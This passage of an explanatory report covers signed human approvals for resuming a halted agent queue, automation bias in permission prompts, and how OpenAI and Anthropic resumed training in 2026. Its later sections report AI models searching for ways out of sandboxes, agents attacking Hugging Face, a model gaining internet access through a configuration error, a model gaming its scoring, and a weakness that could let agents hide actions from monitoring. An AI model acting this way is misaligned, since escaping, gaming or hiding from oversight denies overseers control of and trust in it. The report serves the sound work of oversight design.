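- Signature: a code that the person's private key computes from the other two parts. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if somebody has changed either part.

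The person has three options. "Resume" allows one restart within the stated scope, "deny" permanently forbids the action, and "recalibrate" changes the baseline. The running system may not change its own baseline or the list of people who may sign, so a supervisor can't add itself to that list.

The operator should require a signature after any harmful action. The rule that only a persistent halt needs a signed block, while software may clear a transient one, is too narrow for the overnight queue because it depends on how long the drift lasts, not on what the agent did. If worker 5 had sent four wrong e-mails and then returned to normal, the halt could count as transient, even though four customers had received other people's mail.

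Before it accepts a block, a program checks that the signature is valid, that the signer is on the list and still had authority, that the evidence is recent, and that nobody has used the block before. In Fernandez's tests, "recent" means within 300 seconds. Evidence from 02:43 would be too old at 07:43, so the system has to prepare new evidence at the end of the review, and the operator then has five minutes to sign. Since a countdown encourages people to sign without reading, the operator should finish the review first or set a longer limit.

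Fernandez proves that nobody can alter a signed block unnoticed, or forge one without the private key, and acknowledges that both results follow from known properties of the signature method. The tests agree with the proofs:

- The checking program caught all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or reuse a block.
- When the rules required two signers, it rejected all 2,000 attempts by someone who held only one key.
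- Without the check for reuse, it accepted the same block 1,000 times within the time limit. With the check, it accepted the block once.

These tests are good evidence that the code works, but they involve no human judgment. In the main simulation, a simple rule made the "human" decisions, and the program signed them in the name of a fictional person called Alice. Under the default settings, the rule produced "resume" all 1,800 times. Under stricter settings, it produced "resume" 1,037 times, "deny" 727 times and "recalibrate" 36 times. All of these signatures were valid, so a valid signature doesn't by itself prove that a person looked at anything. Whether it is good evidence of that depends on where the company keeps the signing key.

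The block can't stop a careless or malicious signer, so Fernandez suggests requiring several signers for important decisions. The signature only protects the evidence from later changes, so the evidence may have been false when it was signed. A hash lets an investigator confirm which log the operator had, but the operator still has to read the log.

### Why people approve too quickly

An operator who has slept little and reads "fault repaired, safe to restart" is likely to show automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine without checking it properly.

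Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of permission prompts, suggest that frequent questions make the problem worse. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets commands run without asking. For almost all of them, the rule covered any command or was nearly that broad. Another figure shows that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these figures show how habitually users allow commands, not how often they allow one by mistake.

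Anthropic's test comes closer to measuring mistakes. Each paid tester saw one dangerous command partway through a coding session, and the testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. They weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual.

In this test, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and people caught only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands the classifier caught. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but people seem to have been least useful where the classifier failed. A hurried person is therefore probably an even weaker second check than the earlier calculation suggested, because it assumed that people and the classifier make mistakes independently.

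People also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. These environments are automated exercises in which a model practises a task and receives a score. The faulty ones stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

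For the overnight queue, several measures could make a hasty approval less likely:

- The queue stays frozen if the operator does nothing, and the control for lifting the freeze stays locked until the operator has opened a sample of jobs.
- The operator writes a reason that names the cause, the repair and the test, such as "Addresses slipped one row in the 02:38 import; old list restored; three replays correct." If the operator can't complete that sentence, the review isn't finished.
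- The supervisor shows its own recommendation only after the operator has written the reason.
- The sample sometimes includes a planted job with a wrong address. If the operator approves it, a second person has to review the queue.

Software should choose the sample at random from the jobs that the fault could have affected. If a share s of those jobs is wrong, a sample of n jobs contains at least one wrong job with a probability of about

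1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If one job in ten is wrong, a sample of 10 has a 65% chance of including at least one wrong job, and a sample of 29 has a 95% chance. The operator still has to notice the mistake, so each job should appear next to the mail server's record of where the e-mail went.

Anthropic's test didn't cover any of these measures. Operators who must give a reason can easily end up writing "looks fine" every time, and a planted error loses its effect if the operator always expects one. These measures are most likely to work if freezes are rare. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its classifier did better in the test.

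### How OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to decide when to resume work they had stopped for safety reasons. During limited internal use, an OpenAI model that can work by itself for very long periods kept looking for ways out of its sandbox. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs and added a monitor that evaluates whole sessions instead of single actions.

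Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. In July, several weeks after restoring access, it reported no serious circumvention since then.

This is the same kind of test as replaying worker 5's jobs, and it has the same weakness, because the model may behave differently the second time. OpenAI also graded its own misses and gave no numbers. One "low-severity" case was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine if the command hadn't timed out. The new monitor can pause a session, and the user may resume it after a closer look if the alarm was false. This is convenient, but the user wants the task finished and so has a reason to dismiss the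 alarm.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped the research runs on its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first restored a narrower, more secure way to execute code and then reviewed each workload separately. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

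For its most serious alerts, OpenAI's system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping when in doubt is sensible, but 30 minutes would be too long for the overnight queue, because worker 5 could have sent 40 e-mails in that time at its rate of four every three minutes.

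Anthropic restarted its training in stages too. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to detect attempts to escape from them. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a person to review them and others for a newer version of the classifier. During an earlier overhaul in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments and reinstated them only after repairs. In February, it discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the model had learned to game its scoring, which is like restarting a worker from its last good checkpoint.

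Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed the risk of such severe problems. It has since added tests for the behaviour behind the incidents, including a security task that has no permitted solution.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the research environment, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. This tested much more than whether somebody had corrected the original error. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also describes a move to offline environments.

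However, nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed all the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. An independent check is much easier to arrange for the overnight queue, because a colleague who didn't repair the customer list can run the replays and compare the addresses.
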